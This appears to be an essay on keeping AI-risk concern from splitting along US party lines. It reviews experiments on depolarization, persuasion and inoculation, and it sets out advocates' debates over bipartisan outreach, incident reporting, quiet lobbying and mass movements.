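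The Strengthening Democracy megastudy (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 Americans, and 23 of them reduced dislike of the other party. The most effective ones presented sympathetic people with different political views or emphasized an identity that both sides share. Some of the improvement lasted at least two weeks. But the study did not measure views of a technological risk, and disliking Democrats less may not make a Republican more worried about AI. In separate experiments, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood changed how warmly people felt toward the other party and found no sign that this made them less likely to adopt their own party's positions.

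### How the interventions compare

The table grades each intervention by what it did to partisan gaps. "Strong" means that several large experiments agree.

| Intervention | Effect on the gap | Known to last? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and official guidance | Usually none, since both parties move together | Rarely measured | Strong |
| Messages from the party's own side | Narrows it in some trials, but some messengers repel the other party | Not measured | Moderate, mixed |
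| Moral reframing | Narrows it slightly, if at all | Not known | Weak, mixed |
| Statements of expert consensus | Narrows it on what experts think, less on people's own views | Not known | Moderate |
| Endorsement by both parties | Narrows it in one large experiment, little effect on Republicans in another | Not known | Mixed |
| Deliberation | Narrows it, sometimes by a lot | Partly, after a year | Moderate, few people |
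| Reducing dislike of the other party | Not tested on risks | Partly, after two weeks | Strong on dislike only |

The third column is the most discouraging, because few effects have been shown to last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted. SciCommBites describes an experiment that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how many Americans support climate policies. Most of the effects had gone a week later, although Republicans kept some of their new understanding of what other Republicans think. Action for the Climate Emergency showed people videos about clean energy and found that a month later the effect persisted only among those who had been neutral at the start. An argument over an AI disaster would go on for months, so what people heard later could weaken the effect of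 any single message.

None of these trials concerned AI. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a more relevant one in August. After participants say what they expect from AI, some reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and some on neither. All then divide $100 among four organizations and answer questions about AI policy. Wang planned to finish by November 1, but the registry entry gives no results. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more in how groups respond. Typical effects in this field are several times smaller, so a null result would be weak evidence that there is no effect. The policy questions cover jobs, inequality, discrimination and national security, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about fear of AI escaping human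 control.

### Why calm conditions flatter an intervention

In most of these experiments, people read one message and nobody argued back. In Zaller's model, a reply could undo much of the message's effect. Suppose a Republican has four considerations in favor of taking AI risk seriously and six against, so the chance of a concerned answer is 40%. One persuasive message adds a fifth in favor, raising the chance to 5/11, or 45%. If a party leader replies with one opposing message, the chance falls to 5/12, or 42%, which removes about two-thirds of the increase.

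Now suppose months of argument have left her with 40 considerations in favor and 60 against. She starts at the same 40%, but one more favorable message takes her only to 41/101, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. An intervention tested on a new issue could look nine times as powerful as it would be after a campaign.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, found in an experiment that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change added about 20 percentage points to their estimates of how many scientists agree. This increase disappeared when people also saw a misleading petition against climate science, but a detailed warning about the petition's tricks preserved about 13 points of the gain. AI safety advocates might similarly explain what is wrong with a likely false claim before a politician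 makes it, though a president's claim would be much harder to counter than a petition from strangers.

Vaccination gives a less controlled comparison. Trump's endorsement helped in studies of a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, which surveyed unvaccinated people in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that he was especially persuasive to conservatives. The paper attributes this to timing, because political argument had hardened opinions by then and the people most open to persuasion had already been vaccinated. The YouTube campaign ran six months after that survey and may have worked, so late persuasion may still be possible. Five surveys of 4,998 Americans between April and December 2020, described in Anchorage Daily News' *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (2020),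 found that Democrats' and Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated shifted as their leaders disagreed.

The vaccine trials used Trump himself, an advantage AI safety advocates lack because a Republican senator who warns about AI has to contradict him. No trial has tested messages about AI from a party's lesser figures against opposing messages from its leader. Such a trial would be more useful than another test of a climate message.

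### What AI-safety writers recommend

Jeffrey Heninger drew advice for AI safety from his history of environmentalism, discussed earlier. He thinks the most important step is to build relationships in both parties, with congressional staff and think tanks as well as politicians, and to keep doing so after one party starts to pull away. He also warns against proposing badly designed laws, since a defeat gives opponents something to rally around, and suggests working on local issues, where cross-party alliances are easier to form. He admits that drawing lessons from a single movement is risky.

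Others propose institutions that might give both parties the same facts. One is a confidential database where AI companies would report incidents, modeled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. Another is an annual joint briefing for members of Congress from both parties. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* advises advocates to prepare before the next frightening incident, and warns that forceful arguments and overstated certainty make an audience feel stupid.

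Few of these proposals are based on effects that have been tested. The trials of party messengers give some support to recruiting allies in both parties. Bipartisan briefings resemble the coalition endorsements that worked in the seven-country COVID-19 experiment, but those trials measured voters, while briefings are for legislators. Heninger's advice to state uncertainty in numbers has direct support, because van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that doing so hardly reduces the public's trust.

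Nobody seems to have tested whether incident reporting affects partisan gaps. If it works like other factual information, it would raise concern in both parties without narrowing the gap between them. A confidential database might not raise concern at all, since the public would never see the reports. But companies are more candid when their reports are confidential, so the database's designers would have to decide how much to publish.

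*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues for keeping AI safety apart from other causes. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth and also posts about zoning in her spare time, which would make people start to doubt her warning. The essay accepts that asking governments to regulate computing power is political, but it recommends that safety organizations take no position on anything else, that their public figures keep other opinions private, and that everyone cultivate supporters on the left and the right.

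One reader replied that safety advocates had been wrong to keep their distance from the left, which already wanted to restrain AI companies. He thought people who shared the left's suspicion of the profit motive would have been less eager to join those companies and speed up the race. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance over the dangers of highly capable AI, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis are worried too. An experiment could cheaply settle part of this argument by showing people the same AI warning from an organization that either does or doesn't also campaign on abortion or housing. Until someone runs it, the case for distance rests mainly on the history of climate change, where industry money and the proposed remedies also pushed the parties apart.

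### Staying quiet or building a movement

The writers disagree most about how much public attention AI safety advocates should seek. One side would keep attention low because Congress regularly passes laws with support from both parties when few voters are watching, a pattern some commentators call "Secret Congress." Relatedly, the political scientist Frances Lee found that in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, the parties divided more on an issue when the president took it up. This side therefore thinks advocates should work with interested legislators of both parties on narrow, technical bills and avoid making AI a campaign issue.

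Anton Leicht, the policy specialist who advised Republicans to make some effort to prevent AI harm, also opposes a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his worries that a movement would be "captured by reductive overtones," confuse the policy debate, and associate reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters." A former climate activist told Transformer that alliances with other critics of AI would bring in passionate people with counterproductive ideas, citing the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

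Supporters of a movement reply that quiet victories don't last. Insiders helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, but Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay the act. Investors and AI executives also backed a network of political committees that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The best theoretical support for the movement's side is Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several countries. He found that business tends to get its way when the public isn't paying attention, because politicians then rely on companies' expertise and don't have to worry about voters.

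Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, argues that movements could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public already wants. Its consultant Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from having many groups with different tactics and one overall goal. But climate is an awkward model for anyone who wants to avoid a partisan split. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI's American branch, said that AI must avoid climate's polarization "at all costs." The branch accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

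In experiments on protest, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics, such as blocking roads, reduce public support for a movement. But Simpson, Willer and Feinberg later found that a radical group can make a moderate group in the same movement look better by comparison. Neither result shows how protest affects the gap between the parties.

Advocates had a stronger case for keeping AI risk out of public attention before September 2026. After Trump's "hoax" remarks and the midterm campaign, they can't do that for the whole subject, but they can still seek low attention for particular measures. A rule on reporting incidents might pass quietly because it costs companies little, while a pause or a licensing law would face opposition from a well-funded industry and probably needs public pressure.

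Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which combined petitions and popular support with patient work in Parliament. It took 20 years to end the British trade, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more, which is longer than many people who worry about AI expect to have.

The choice also depends on what party leaders say when public attention rises. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, complained in *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) that "accelerationists" and "safetyists" were already defining themselves against each other and missing most of what happened in AI policy. If those camps come to align with the two parties, a larger movement would mostly recruit people on one side. As long as Republican politicians such as Hawley are willing to lead hearings and sponsor bills, public pressure can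 reach both parties, and advocates have good reason to give those allies a prominent role before the next incident.
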